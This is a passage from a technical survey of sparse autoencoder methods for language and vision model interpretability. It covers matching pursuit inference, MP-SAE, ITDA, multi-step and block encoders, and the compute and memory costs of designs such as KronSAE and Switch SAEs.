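For the activation x = (1, 0.5) and the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the projections are 1, 1.1 and 0.5. A tied encoder that keeps the two largest projections selects (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). These vectors overlap heavily, so adding both, each scaled by its full projection, counts much of the activation twice.

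Pursuit also selects (0.8, 0.6) first, then subtracts 1.1 times this vector, which leaves (0.12, −0.16). The largest positive projection is now 0.12, onto (1, 0). Classical pursuit compares projections by absolute value, so it would instead choose (0, 1), where the projection is −0.16.

| Method | Vectors and values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied top 2 | 1.1 × (0.8, 0.6), 1 × (1, 0) | (1.88, 0.66) | 0.80 |
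| Pursuit, largest positive projection | 1.1 × (0.8, 0.6), 0.12 × (1, 0) | (1, 0.66) | 0.026 |
| Pursuit, either sign | 1.1 × (0.8, 0.6), −0.16 × (0, 1) | (0.88, 0.5) | 0.014 |
| Orthogonal pursuit, either sign | 1.25 × (0.8, 0.6), −0.25 × (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |

The first two methods select the same vectors, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.026 comes entirely from the values.

A trained encoder with separate weights could correct part of this. If the first two latents had encoder vectors (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), their values would be 0.33 and 0.83, which reproduce x exactly. But these encoder vectors would not suit every activation. For (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), they would give the first latent a value of −0.33 even though its decoder vector is part of the sum.

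Each pursuit step reduces the squared error by the square of the selected projection, so an extra step can never make the reconstruction worse. With positive projections, the error in the example falls from 1.25 to 0.04 and then to 0.026.

But ordinary matching pursuit doesn't revise earlier values. After the second step, the residual is no longer perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), so 1.1 is no longer the best value for that vector. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by refitting all the selected values after each step. In two dimensions, any two vectors that point along different lines can reproduce the activation exactly, which is why the last row has no error.

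Gradient pursuit approximates the refit in orthogonal pursuit. According to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), it needs only matrix multiplications, whereas orthogonal pursuit solves a system of equations at each step. That makes gradient pursuit easier to run on GPUs.

### Better codes for a trained decoder

The most direct way to separate the code from the decoder is to train an SAE, discard its encoder, and compute each code with a pursuit algorithm. Researchers call this inference-time optimisation. The Gated SAE paper used it to compare decoders from different training methods independently of encoder quality. Experimenters can also vary L0 without retraining, so they can plot reconstruction quality against sparsity for a single decoder.

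*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied gradient pursuit to published SAEs with an L0 of about 60 for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the same number of active latents for each activation as the original encoder. Pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, the part that no linear map from the activation can predict. The original encoders therefore did nearly as well as pursuit, and most of the error had some other source.

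*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the latents chosen by orthogonal pursuit and by the trained encoder in an SAE where each latent connects to only a few positions of the activation. With seven connections per latent, the two agreed on about 82% of the active latents. Refitting the values lowered the relative error by 0.024. For an ordinary dense SAE, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster than pursuit.

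Neither result shows whether the decoder vectors are right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations by training on some combinations of concepts and testing on others. For iterative inference they used FISTA, which solves the L1-penalised problem separately for each activation. Given the true decoder, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly, even with 10,000 concepts. A simple classifier trained on those codes predicted a property of one concept in unseen combinations with about 97% accuracy.

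Running FISTA with a trained SAE's decoder hardly improved on the SAE's own encoder, even when FISTA started from the encoder's code. The decoder vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions, and better inference could not compensate for that.

Alternating between FISTA and decoder updates found a much better decoder when there were few concepts. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, ten present at a time, the correlation with the true codes rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. More data did not produce the same improvement in SAEs. But with 5,000 concepts this method failed too, and its decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true directions.

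The advantage was much smaller on real language models. The researchers trained classifiers on codes for eight text datasets, using Gemma 2 2B and 16,384 latents. Average accuracy was 95.8% for the FISTA method, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. The FISTA method beat the SAE on all eight datasets, but it changed both the decoder and the code, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The experiment also didn't test unseen combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text.

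Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the decoder is the bottleneck. This is true of finished SAEs, but poor inference during training may be part of the cause. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that the codes determine how training updates the decoder, so bad codes can produce a bad decoder. Replacing the encoder after training can't prevent this, so a fairer test of better inference is to use it throughout training.

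### Training with matching pursuit

The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) does this with tied weights. Training adjusts the decoder vectors to reduce the error left after the last step.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* first tested MP-SAE on a synthetic hierarchy of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. A child could appear only with its parent and never with a sibling. Parents were perpendicular to their children, and the experimenters varied the similarity between siblings.

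ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it but distorted the relationships between siblings. MP-SAE recovered all the concepts when the similarity between siblings was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly recovered that similarity, and at 0.9 it kept parents and children separate but lost much of the similarity between siblings.

These results don't show that pursuit prevented the absorption. MP-SAE was the only model in the test with tied weights, and tying alone had prevented absorption in a similar toy model. A tied SAE with a one-pass encoder would have been a useful control. The test also had 20 dimensions for 20 concepts, so it didn't involve superposition, where one-pass encoders should have the most trouble. MP-SAE could also keep adding latents until the residual was small, while the other models had to match the true average of 1.36 active concepts.

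On four vision models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT), MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same L0. All the dictionaries were 25 times as wide as the activation, so MP-SAE had about half as many weights as the others. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found the same on images of handwritten digits. With ten active latents, MP-SAE also kept improving as they widened the dictionary, while the other SAEs levelled off.

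When MP-SAE encodes the digits, the latents it selects first tend to have large values and decoder vectors that look like whole digits. Later latents add individual pen strokes. Costa and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy from coarse to fine, although large contributions would come first in any greedy method.

In both papers, MP-SAE's decoder vectors overlapped more than those of other SAEs, but the ones it selected for the same activation overlapped less. Matching pursuit makes this possible because subtracting one vector's contribution also removes most of what a similar vector would match. A one-pass encoder gives both vectors high values, so training pushes its decoder vectors towards being nearly perpendicular. Matching pursuit could therefore have an advantage if a network represents related concepts in similar directions.

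### Changing the sparsity after training

Because each step can only reduce the error, users can run MP-SAE for more or fewer steps than it used in training. On DINOv2, MP-SAE's error kept falling as the number of active latents grew. The error of TopK SAEs could rise when more latents were active than in training, and the error of ReLU SAEs levelled off because they had no more active latents to add.

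A small test on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories gave similar results. All the SAEs had about 100 active latents in training. MP-SAE's error kept falling well beyond 100 latents, while the TopK SAE's error rose sharply. Early in training, however, MP-SAE's error stopped falling after a certain number of steps. Pursuit guarantees that the error won't rise, but how much each extra step helps depends on the decoder vectors that training has found.

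This flexibility is useful because the right L0 is unknown, but the L0 used in training still influences which decoder vectors the model learns.

### Latents that combine concepts

Choosing the largest projection first can favour vectors that combine several concepts. In the worked example, the activation (1, 0.5) is exactly 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1). If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the true concepts, (0.8, 0.6) is a mixture of both. Matching pursuit chooses the mixture first because its direction is closest to the activation's. After two steps it has still not found the exact two-vector solution, and it can't remove its first choice later.

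Jerpelea and Ananthram briefly raise this objection, writing that greedy subtraction encourages a new form of feature composition. They did not test it, but a larger synthetic study found a closely related problem.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies and correlations among the concepts and an average of 34 present in each activation. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations, using L0 values from 15 to 45 and five seeds per value. They found that MP-SAEs used overlaps between concepts to improve reconstruction without learning the true concepts, while Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best latents. They also report that MP-SAEs trained on language models reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench.

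The likely cause is that pursuit chooses each latent to fit the residual left by the previous ones. With four times as many concepts as latents, many concepts have no latent of their own. Once pursuit has subtracted the concepts it can represent, the residual consists largely of concepts without latents. The next step selects whichever decoder vector overlaps with this residual, which lowers the error but activates a latent whose concept may be absent. A one-pass encoder doesn't use the residual, so it has less opportunity to do this.

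This should also make us cautious about MP-SAE's results on vision-language models. CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, but ordinary SAEs trained on it mostly learn latents that respond to only one of the two. MP-SAE learned many that respond to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that its early steps remove what is specific to images or text, which lets later steps find shared concepts. But latents that fit residuals from both kinds of input would also respond to both, even without representing a shared concept. The paper gives an example about zebras but doesn't test whether these latents generally have one meaning.

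The paper also proposes that MP-SAE can find concepts that no single linear map can detect, because each residual depends on the earlier choices. It suggests these concepts might account for some of the error ordinary SAEs leave. The experiment on Gemma 2 9B offers little support for this, since pursuit hardly reduced the nonlinear error. But that experiment used decoders trained with ordinary encoders, and a decoder trained with pursuit might reduce the error more.

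### Dictionaries made of stored activations

If pursuit computes the code, the decoder need not be learned by gradient descent. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build the decoder from the language model's activations. They start with the most common activations and use pursuit to reconstruct new ones. If the squared error exceeds a chosen threshold, they scale the new activation to unit length and add it to the decoder.

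In the worked example, classical pursuit left an error of 0.014. With a threshold of 0.01, ITDA would add x to the dictionary as (0.89, 0.45), and one latent could then reproduce x. With a threshold of 0.02, it would add nothing. The threshold therefore determines the dictionary width, which the experimenter chooses directly in an ordinary SAE.

ITDA trains in about 1% of the time an SAE takes and needs about a million tokens rather than hundreds of millions. This allowed Leask and colleagues to apply it to the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The largest models with open-source SAEs at the time had 27 billion parameters.

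ITDA's reconstruction quality depended on the model. On Pythia models, replacing activations with ITDA's reconstructions changed the language model's predictions about as much as replacing them with an SAE's, or slightly more. On Gemma 2 2B, ITDA did substantially worse than SAEs. Its automated interpretability scores were comparable to those of SAEs.

Each entry is also labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. Researchers can compare two language models by counting the labels their dictionaries share, which they can't do with learned decoder vectors. But the label doesn't show which aspect of the activation matters. An activation for "Paris" may combine directions for a city, France, a capital letter and the topic of the text, and ITDA stores such mixtures as single decoder vectors. The poor result on Gemma also suggests that pursuit can't always make up for an untrained decoder.

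### Learned encoders with several steps

Another option is to keep a learned encoder but let it revise its code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use five steps:

$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\big(S\,z^{(i-1)} + W(x-b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0$$

AbsTopK keeps the k values furthest from zero, including negative ones. The learned matrix S connects every latent to every other. If two decoder vectors overlap, S can have a negative weight between their latents, so that a high value for one lowers the other at the next step. Matching pursuit has a similar effect because it subtracts each selected latent's contribution from the residual, but this encoder can also drop a latent it selected earlier.

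The table compares this encoder with a one-pass version. Both use AbsTopK and a penalty on overlap between decoder vectors that are likely to be active together. All models have 4,096 latents. Agreement is the number of latents active in both of two training runs, as a share of those active in either.

| Data | Error, one step | Error, five steps | Agreement, one step | Agreement, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
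| Synthetic, random directions | 0.318 | 0.001 | 49% | 99.7% |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.319 | 0.040 | 50% | 87% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.179 | 0.148 | 53% | 38% |
| DINOv2 | 0.237 | 0.191 | 59% | 36% |

On the synthetic data, better inference solved most of the problem. Part of the improvement came from the decoder, since the five-step models also learned more consistent decoder vectors. On the real networks, the error fell by nearly a fifth, but both the codes and the decoder vectors became less consistent between runs.

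Nelson and colleagues also ran orthogonal pursuit on the decoders of the one-step models. On synthetic data with random directions, this raised agreement from 49% to 91%, so the decoders were good and the encoder had limited agreement. On Pythia, it lowered agreement from 53% to 47%. A more thorough search does not raise agreement between two models if their decoders allow many almost equally good codes.

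The lower error had mixed effects on SAEBench. With five steps, the language model's loss fell from 4.00 to 3.91, but accuracy at detecting concepts hardly changed, and the score for removing spurious correlations fell from 0.35 to 0.29. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to optimisation rather than to the encoder's form. The models compared also differ in size, since S has 16.8 million entries (4,096 × 4,096), while the encoder and decoder matrices together have 6.3 million. Using the weights in S for a wider dictionary instead might also have reduced the error.

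### Pursuit with blocks

At each step, block orthogonal matching pursuit adds the block that best matches the residual and refits the coordinates of all blocks selected so far.

*Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009) proves when this finds the right blocks. The condition given earlier for SASA applies when the vectors inside each block are perpendicular. In the general case, all s active blocks are certain to be found if

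$$s < \tfrac12\left(1+\frac{1-(b-1)\,\nu}{\mu}\right)$$

where b is the block size and ν is the largest cosine similarity between two vectors in the same block. The overlap between blocks, μ, is the largest singular value of D_gᵀD_h for any two blocks g and h. With blocks of six and μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers five active blocks if ν = 0, but only two if ν = 0.1. This is a reason to keep the vectors in a block perpendicular, as the Grassmannian design does.

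Knowing the blocks strengthens the guarantee. For single vectors, orthogonal pursuit always succeeds if fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ₁) vectors are active, where μ₁ is the largest cosine similarity between any two vectors. If μ₁ is 0.05, this covers up to ten active vectors. If the vectors inside each block are perpendicular and μ is 0.1, the block guarantee covers up to five active blocks of six vectors each, or 30 vectors.

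SASA and the block-sparse featurizers select their blocks in one pass, so neither guarantee applies to them. Better inference might still help them, as it helped the mixture of factor analyzers when Fel and colleagues changed how that model computed its code.

### When better inference is not enough

On trained SAEs for language models, the gain from better inference alone is modest. The 3–5% reduction on Gemma 2 9B is roughly comparable to the gain from doubling the number of latents, which lowers total error by about 4–7%, depending on the starting width, according to Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models. Using better inference throughout training has a larger effect, as MP-SAE and the five-step encoder show, but it also changes the decoder.

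Inference can correct latent values distorted by overlapping decoder vectors and adapt the number of active latents to each activation, but it can't supply a concept that the decoder lacks. Adding latents addresses that shortage, but it doesn't correct decoder vectors that point in the wrong directions, the problem Barin-Pacela and colleagues found.

A standard decoder can exactly reproduce a concept with several dimensions if enough suitable latents are active, so accuracy doesn't require blocks. A block does keep the concept's vectors together, which better latent values can't do.

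Pursuit also can't replace the matrices in MxD or MOLT, because those models have to predict a layer's output from its input, and pursuit needs that output to calculate the residual.

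## Compute and memory

Matching pursuit saves encoder weights but needs more computation for each activation. The increase depends on how an SAE's operations are split between the encoder and decoder. In a TopK SAE, nearly all of them are in the encoder, so many decoder choices hardly affect the computation needed to run the SAE.

### Operations per activation

Let d be the length of the activation, F the number of decoder vectors and k the number of active latents. The encoder compares the activation with F vectors of length d, which takes dF multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The decoder only has to add up k vectors:

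$$\text{cost} = \underbrace{dF}_{\text{encode}} + \underbrace{dk}_{\text{decode}}$$

For Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304. With F = 65,536 and k = 64, encoding takes 151 million multiply-adds and decoding takes 0.15 million. The table compares other ways of using the same number of decoder vectors.

| Design | Multiply-adds to find the code |
|---|---|
| TopK, separate or tied weights | 151 million |
| Blocks of four, 16 active | 151 million |
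| 64 steps of pursuit, rescanning the dictionary | 9,664 million |
| 64 steps of pursuit, stored inner products | 155 million |

Tying the weights doesn't reduce the number of operations, because the encoder still has to compare the activation with every vector. Blocks don't reduce it either, because the encoder has to compute all the coordinates of every block before it can compare the blocks' norms. Computing the norms adds only 65,536 multiply-adds. If a designer instead keeps the number of latents fixed and replaces each one with a block of four, encoding takes four times as many operations.

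MP-SAE and other pursuit methods compare the residual with the whole dictionary at each step, so 64 steps cost 64 times as much as one encoder pass. A standard shortcut avoids the rescanning. After pursuit selects vector j with value z, the new projection onto any vector i is

$$w_i\cdot r_{t+1} = w_i\cdot r_t - z\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

If the inner products of all pairs of decoder vectors are already in memory, each step takes only F multiply-adds, and 64 steps take 4.2 million. But storing all F² (4.3 billion) products as 32-bit numbers takes 17 GB, compared with 0.6 GB for the decoder.

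Training also changes the decoder, which makes the stored products out of date. Recalculating them takes dF² multiply-adds, as many as encoding 65,536 activations. For a batch of 8,192 activations, recalculating the products and encoding the batch once takes as much compute as 73,728 encoder passes, which is still less than the 524,288 needed for rescanning.

Operation counts can understate differences in running time. The 11,000-fold difference in running time in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* is far larger than the difference in operation counts, presumably because orthogonal pursuit must run its steps one after another and refit the values at each step.

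### Memory during training

Training usually keeps four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient, and two running averages that the Adam optimiser uses to set the size of each update. An SAE with separate encoder and decoder matrices has 2dF weights, so with 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, it needs

$$2dF \times 4 \times 4 = 32\,dF \text{ bytes}$$

For a sparse autoencoder with input dimension d = 4,096 and F = 65,536 features, the weights and training state take 8.6 GB. Tying the encoder and decoder weights reduces this to 4.3 GB, while grouping the same decoder vectors into blocks doesn't change memory use. After training, only the weights are needed, and they take 2.1 GB if untied.

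The encoder's outputs before the sparsity rule, called pre-activations, also take up memory, in an amount that grows with both the batch and the dictionary. A batch of 8,192 activations has 8,192 × 65,536 pre-activations, which take up another 2.1 GB. At the batch size of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues used for most experiments, computing the pre-activations for 16 million latents all at once would take 8.8 TB. They split their largest SAE 512 ways.

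In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured a peak memory use of about 6.4 GB for d = 2,304 and F = 65,536, whereas the formula gives 4.8 GB. Their batch had only 64 activations, whose pre-activations take 17 MB, so most of the difference probably comes from temporary copies of the weight matrices.

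### Sparse decoder kernels

Decoding takes little compute only if the program skips the zeros in the sparse code. Ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't skip them, so decoding takes as many operations as encoding. Gao and colleagues wrote two kernels, which are small programs that run on a GPU. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and the other calculates only selected entries of a matrix product.

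These kernels also help with the gradients, because a latent that TopK has set to zero receives none from the reconstruction error. For the example with 65,536 latents, the multiply-adds per activation are:

| Part of a training step | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | 151 million | 151 million |
| Decode | 151 million | 0.15 million |
| Gradient of the decoder | 151 million | 0.15 million |
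| Gradient of the latent values | 151 million | 0.15 million |
| Gradient of the encoder | 151 million | 0.15 million |
| Gradient of the input bias | 151 million | close to zero |

The last row needs almost no work because the program adds up the gradients for the whole batch before multiplying them by the encoder matrix. The total falls from 906 million to about 152 million, close to the theoretical limit of a sixfold saving. The first row can't shrink in the same way because TopK needs all the pre-activations to find the largest.

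Balagansky and colleagues cut the time per training step from 10.5 to 9.9 milliseconds by calculating the squared error inside the decoder kernel. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, saves more compute by reducing the number of training runs needed. It adds the active latents' contributions one at a time, from the largest value to the smallest, and trains the SAE to reconstruct well after each addition. A training step with this method took 10.1 milliseconds with up to 128 active latents.

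On Gemma 2 2B, this single SAE matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32, while the ordinary SAEs' scores fell. A one-pass encoder can therefore have some of MP-SAE's flexibility without the extra steps, but only up to the largest number of active latents used in training.

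Sparse decoding matters most for cross-layer transcoders, whose decoders are much larger than their encoders. For the Qwen3-8B transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained, dense decoding takes 18.5 times as many operations as encoding. With 360 active latents, sparse decoding takes about 27 million multiply-adds, while encoding takes 4.8 billion.

Training used 128 GPUs, so communication between them mattered too. In the usual arrangement, each GPU encodes and decodes its own share of the latents, and the GPUs then add up their partial reconstructions. In the new arrangement, each GPU still encodes its share of the latents but decodes only some positions of the output, so the GPUs exchange only the active latents.

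| Arrangement | Calculation | Communication | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder split by latent | 0.80 s | 0.22 s | 1.03 s |
| Decoder split by position, dense decoding | 0.45 s | 0.10 s | 0.55 s |
| Decoder split by position, sparse decoding | 0.28 s | 0.07 s | 0.36 s |

The training step became 2.9 times as fast, but about 70% of the time saved came from splitting the decoder differently, before the program skipped any zeros. This arrangement suits TopK particularly well because the number of active latents is known in advance, whereas with JumpReLU it varies from token to token.

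### KronSAE: building latents from pairs

Once sparse kernels have made the decoder cheap, further savings have to come from the encoder. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce the number of vectors that the encoder compares with the activation. Their KronSAE divides the latents into h groups, called heads. Each head computes m base values u and n extension values v, which they call pre-latents, and every pair forms one latent:

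$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{u_i\,v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

TopK then selects among all F = hmn latents, each of which has its own decoder vector. For example, a head with base values 4 and −1 and extension values 9, 1 and −2 produces six latents from five projections. The first base value gives latents of 6, 2 and 0, and the second gives three zeros.

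The encoder takes d × h(m + n) multiply-adds instead of d × hmn, a ratio of 1/m + 1/n, so the saving is greater in larger heads. With h = 1,024 and m = n = 4, there are 16,384 latents but 8,192 pre-latents. On Gemma 2 2B, this halves the encoder's multiply-adds from 37.7 million to 18.9 million. The pairwise products add only 16,384 multiplications.

Memory falls by less because the decoder still has 16,384 vectors, so the total number of weights drops by a quarter. The simple implementation that Kurochkin and colleagues published also calculates every latent before applying TopK, so it still holds 16,384 values for each activation. Mixture of Decoders, by contrast, saves weights by factorising the decoder.

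In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, KronSAE could cut encoder operations by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. In two of the three layers tested, however, its reconstruction was on par with TopK's when m = 1, a setting that requires slightly more encoder operations than an ordinary SAE, by a factor of 1 + 1/n. The result also depends on the sparsity rule. In one comparison, KronSAE explained slightly more variance than an ordinary SAE when both used TopK, but about two percentage points less when both used JumpReLU.

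KronSAE also usually had lower mean and full absorption than TopK SAEs, with about the same amount of feature splitting. Kurochkin and colleagues measured this on the first-letter test with 16,384 latents, 8 to 64 of them active. They suggest that requiring both pre-latents to be active limits absorption.

That rule can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't force a general latent to fire when a specific one does. A "mammal" latent could still stay off for pigs if one of its pre-latents did. But each pre-latent helps form several latents, so switching it off for pigs would also switch off the other latents that depend on it. Sharing pre-latents may therefore discourage absorption.

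Interpretability scores rose with m and, when m was at least 2, matched or exceeded those of the corresponding standard designs. KronSAE's latents also responded to a narrower range of tokens. Such latents tend to score well, as they did in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model, so some of the improvement may reflect narrower latents rather than better ones.

The pre-latents were harder to interpret. One responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. It formed a latent for directional terms when paired with an extension for regions, and a latent for spirituality when paired with an extension for spiritual concepts. These combinations behave like a logical AND. But when paired with a third extension, for specific names and abbreviations, it formed a latent for steroids and hormones, which one would not expect from the description of either the pre-latent or the extension.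 Researchers therefore still have to examine each latent individually.

### Switch SAEs: routing to one expert

Another way to shorten the encoder's search is to look at only part of the dictionary. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides the latents among N smaller SAEs, called experts. A router sends each activation to the expert it scores highest. That expert encodes and decodes the activation with TopK, and its output is multiplied by the router's probability for that expert so that the reconstruction error also trains the router. A second loss penalizes uneven use of the experts.

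The router compares the activation with N vectors and the chosen expert compares it with F/N, so encoding costs

$$d\left(N + \frac{F}{N}\right)$$

With 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using eight experts reduces encoding from 151 million multiply-adds to 18.9 million. The count is lowest at N = √F, which is 256 experts here, for a total of 1.2 million. Adding more experts increases the count again, because the router's computation grows faster than the expert's shrinks.

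The router already adds noticeable compute in some published tests. Mudide and colleagues say that their SAEs, with 128 experts and 24,576 latents, use up to 128 times fewer operations than a standard SAE. Their full formula, which includes the router and a dense decoder, gives a reduction of 96 times.

Switch SAEs were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with about 820 million tokens. In the comparison at equal compute, each expert had 24,576 latents, as many as the standard SAE. Switch SAEs with two, four or eight experts had lower error than TopK SAEs across a wide range of sparsity levels. In a separate test with 32 active latents, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute.

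This advantage requires more memory, because eight experts of that width have 196,608 latents and about 302 million weights, eight times as many as the standard SAE. Under the formula above, training memory rises from 0.6 GB to 4.8 GB, but the experts can run on separate GPUs.

Switch SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK SAEs with the same total number of latents, and so nearly the same number of weights. The table shows results for eight experts with 64 active latents.

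| Activations | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, Switch | Cross-entropy score, TopK | Cross-entropy score, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 84.6% | 80.3% | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 78.2% | 73.3% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 96.1% | 95.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

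The loss was small in the residual stream but substantial on attention and MLP outputs. Mudide and colleagues suggest that duplicated latents caused the loss. If activations containing the same concept go to different experts, each expert has to learn that concept separately. In the Switch SAEs, 5–10% of decoder vectors had a near-copy, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while the TopK SAE had almost none.

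Near-copies alone probably explain little of the gap. By the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, losing 10% of the latents would raise the width-dependent part of the error by only about 2%, while on Gemma the Switch SAE left about 15% more variance unexplained than TopK. A more serious limitation may be that only one expert can respond to each activation, even when the activation contains concepts learned by different experts.

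At equal compute, Switch SAE latents had about the same interpretability scores as TopK latents. At equal width, their descriptions were better than those of TopK latents for identifying text on which a latent fired, but worse for ruling out text on which it didn't. Mudide and colleagues did not test steering or circuit analysis, which could be harder when each expert has a different latent for the same concept.

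Kurochkin and colleagues combined routing with KronSAE by replacing the encoder in each of eight experts with a KronSAE encoder. Reconstruction matched that of the ordinary Switch SAE in most settings. With m = n = 4, this combination would need about a sixteenth of a standard encoder's operations.

### Using several experts at once

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Scale SAE, which sends each activation to two or more experts instead of one and applies a single TopK rule across all their latents. One expert can therefore supply most of the active latents for one token and few for the next.

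They also change the encoder. In each expert, they take the average of the encoder vectors and increase every vector's difference from that average by a learned factor:

$$\hat{v}_i = \bar{v} + (1+\omega)(v_i - \bar{v})$$

If the average is (1, 1) and ω = 0.5, the vector (1.2, 0.9) becomes (1.3, 0.85). An ordinary encoder could learn that vector directly, so this step changes training but not what the SAE can represent.

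Xu and colleagues report 24% lower error than earlier expert-based SAEs and 99% fewer near-duplicate latents. Most of the drop in error came from using two experts instead of one, and adding more helped little. This supports the idea that routing to a single expert was a large part of the problem.

The comparison with a standard SAE is less convincing. Scale SAE had 24,576 latents on GPT-2 and used 768 of them for each activation, so the researchers gave the TopK SAE only 768 latents to match the compute. That is no more latents than the activation has dimensions, and far fewer than researchers normally use. With 32 to 128 active latents, Scale SAE had 37–43% lower error than the best baseline, but on a biomedical dataset its cross-entropy score was about the same as TopK's.

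The compute comparison also leaves out the router, which, with 256 experts, needs a third as many operations as the 768 latents it selects. In the same study, a Switch SAE with 32 experts did no better than the narrow TopK SAE, although Mudide and colleagues had found a clear advantage for Switch SAEs at equal compute. Their experts were 32 times as wide, so routing may work poorly when each expert has too few latents.

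### The cost of collecting activations

The language model has to produce an activation before an SAE can train on it. Dalili and Mahdavi timed both steps for one million tokens on Mistral-7B and found that producing the activations took about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes on them.

Operation counts make this ratio plausible. A model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 7 billion multiply-adds per token. SASA had 32,768 decoder vectors, so its encoder needs 134 million, and a training step needs about 805 million if all six parts are dense. The language model needs 9 to 52 times as many operations as SASA training, depending on how well the training code uses sparsity.

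The measured ratio probably overstates the compute needed, because Dalili and Mahdavi timed a full pass through the 32-layer model, while SASA needed only the activations that enter layer 8. Stopping there would save about three quarters of the computation and reduce the ratio to about 6.

In a single training run, halving the SAE's training time would shorten the whole process by only 2% at a ratio of 25 and by about 7% at a ratio of 6. A method that needs fewer activations could save much more, which is one reason ITDA takes so little compute.

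Encoding takes a larger share of the compute when the dictionary is very wide. With d = 4,096, an SAE with about 1.7 million latents needs as many operations to encode an activation as a 7-billion-parameter model needs for a full pass. At 16 million latents, the encoder needs about ten times as many operations as the model, so KronSAE or expert routing could save most of the combined total.

SAEs can need more compute than the language model when many of them use activations from the same pass. One pass through Qwen3-1.7B can supply activations for all 84 sites at which He and colleagues trained SAEs. With 65,536 latents at each site, the encoders together need about 11 billion multiply-adds per token, several times as many as the language model. He and colleagues used 14 GPUs and describe training a full suite as highly resource-intensive.

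Saving activations for later runs avoids rerunning the language model but takes a lot of storage. Dalili and Mahdavi trained on Mistral activations from 500 million tokens, which would take about 4 TB to store for one layer as 16-bit numbers. Cross-layer transcoders need far more storage because each token has an input and an output at every MLP layer. Saving all of these for the 3.2 billion tokens that Zhuo and colleagues used would take about 1.9 PB.

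They instead generated activations during training and kept a buffer of activations for only 163,840 tokens, which would take about 97 GB as 16-bit numbers. To mix text from many sources, they sampled at most 512 tokens from each sequence and discarded the rest. This saves storage but requires extra computation, since the language model also has to process the discarded tokens.
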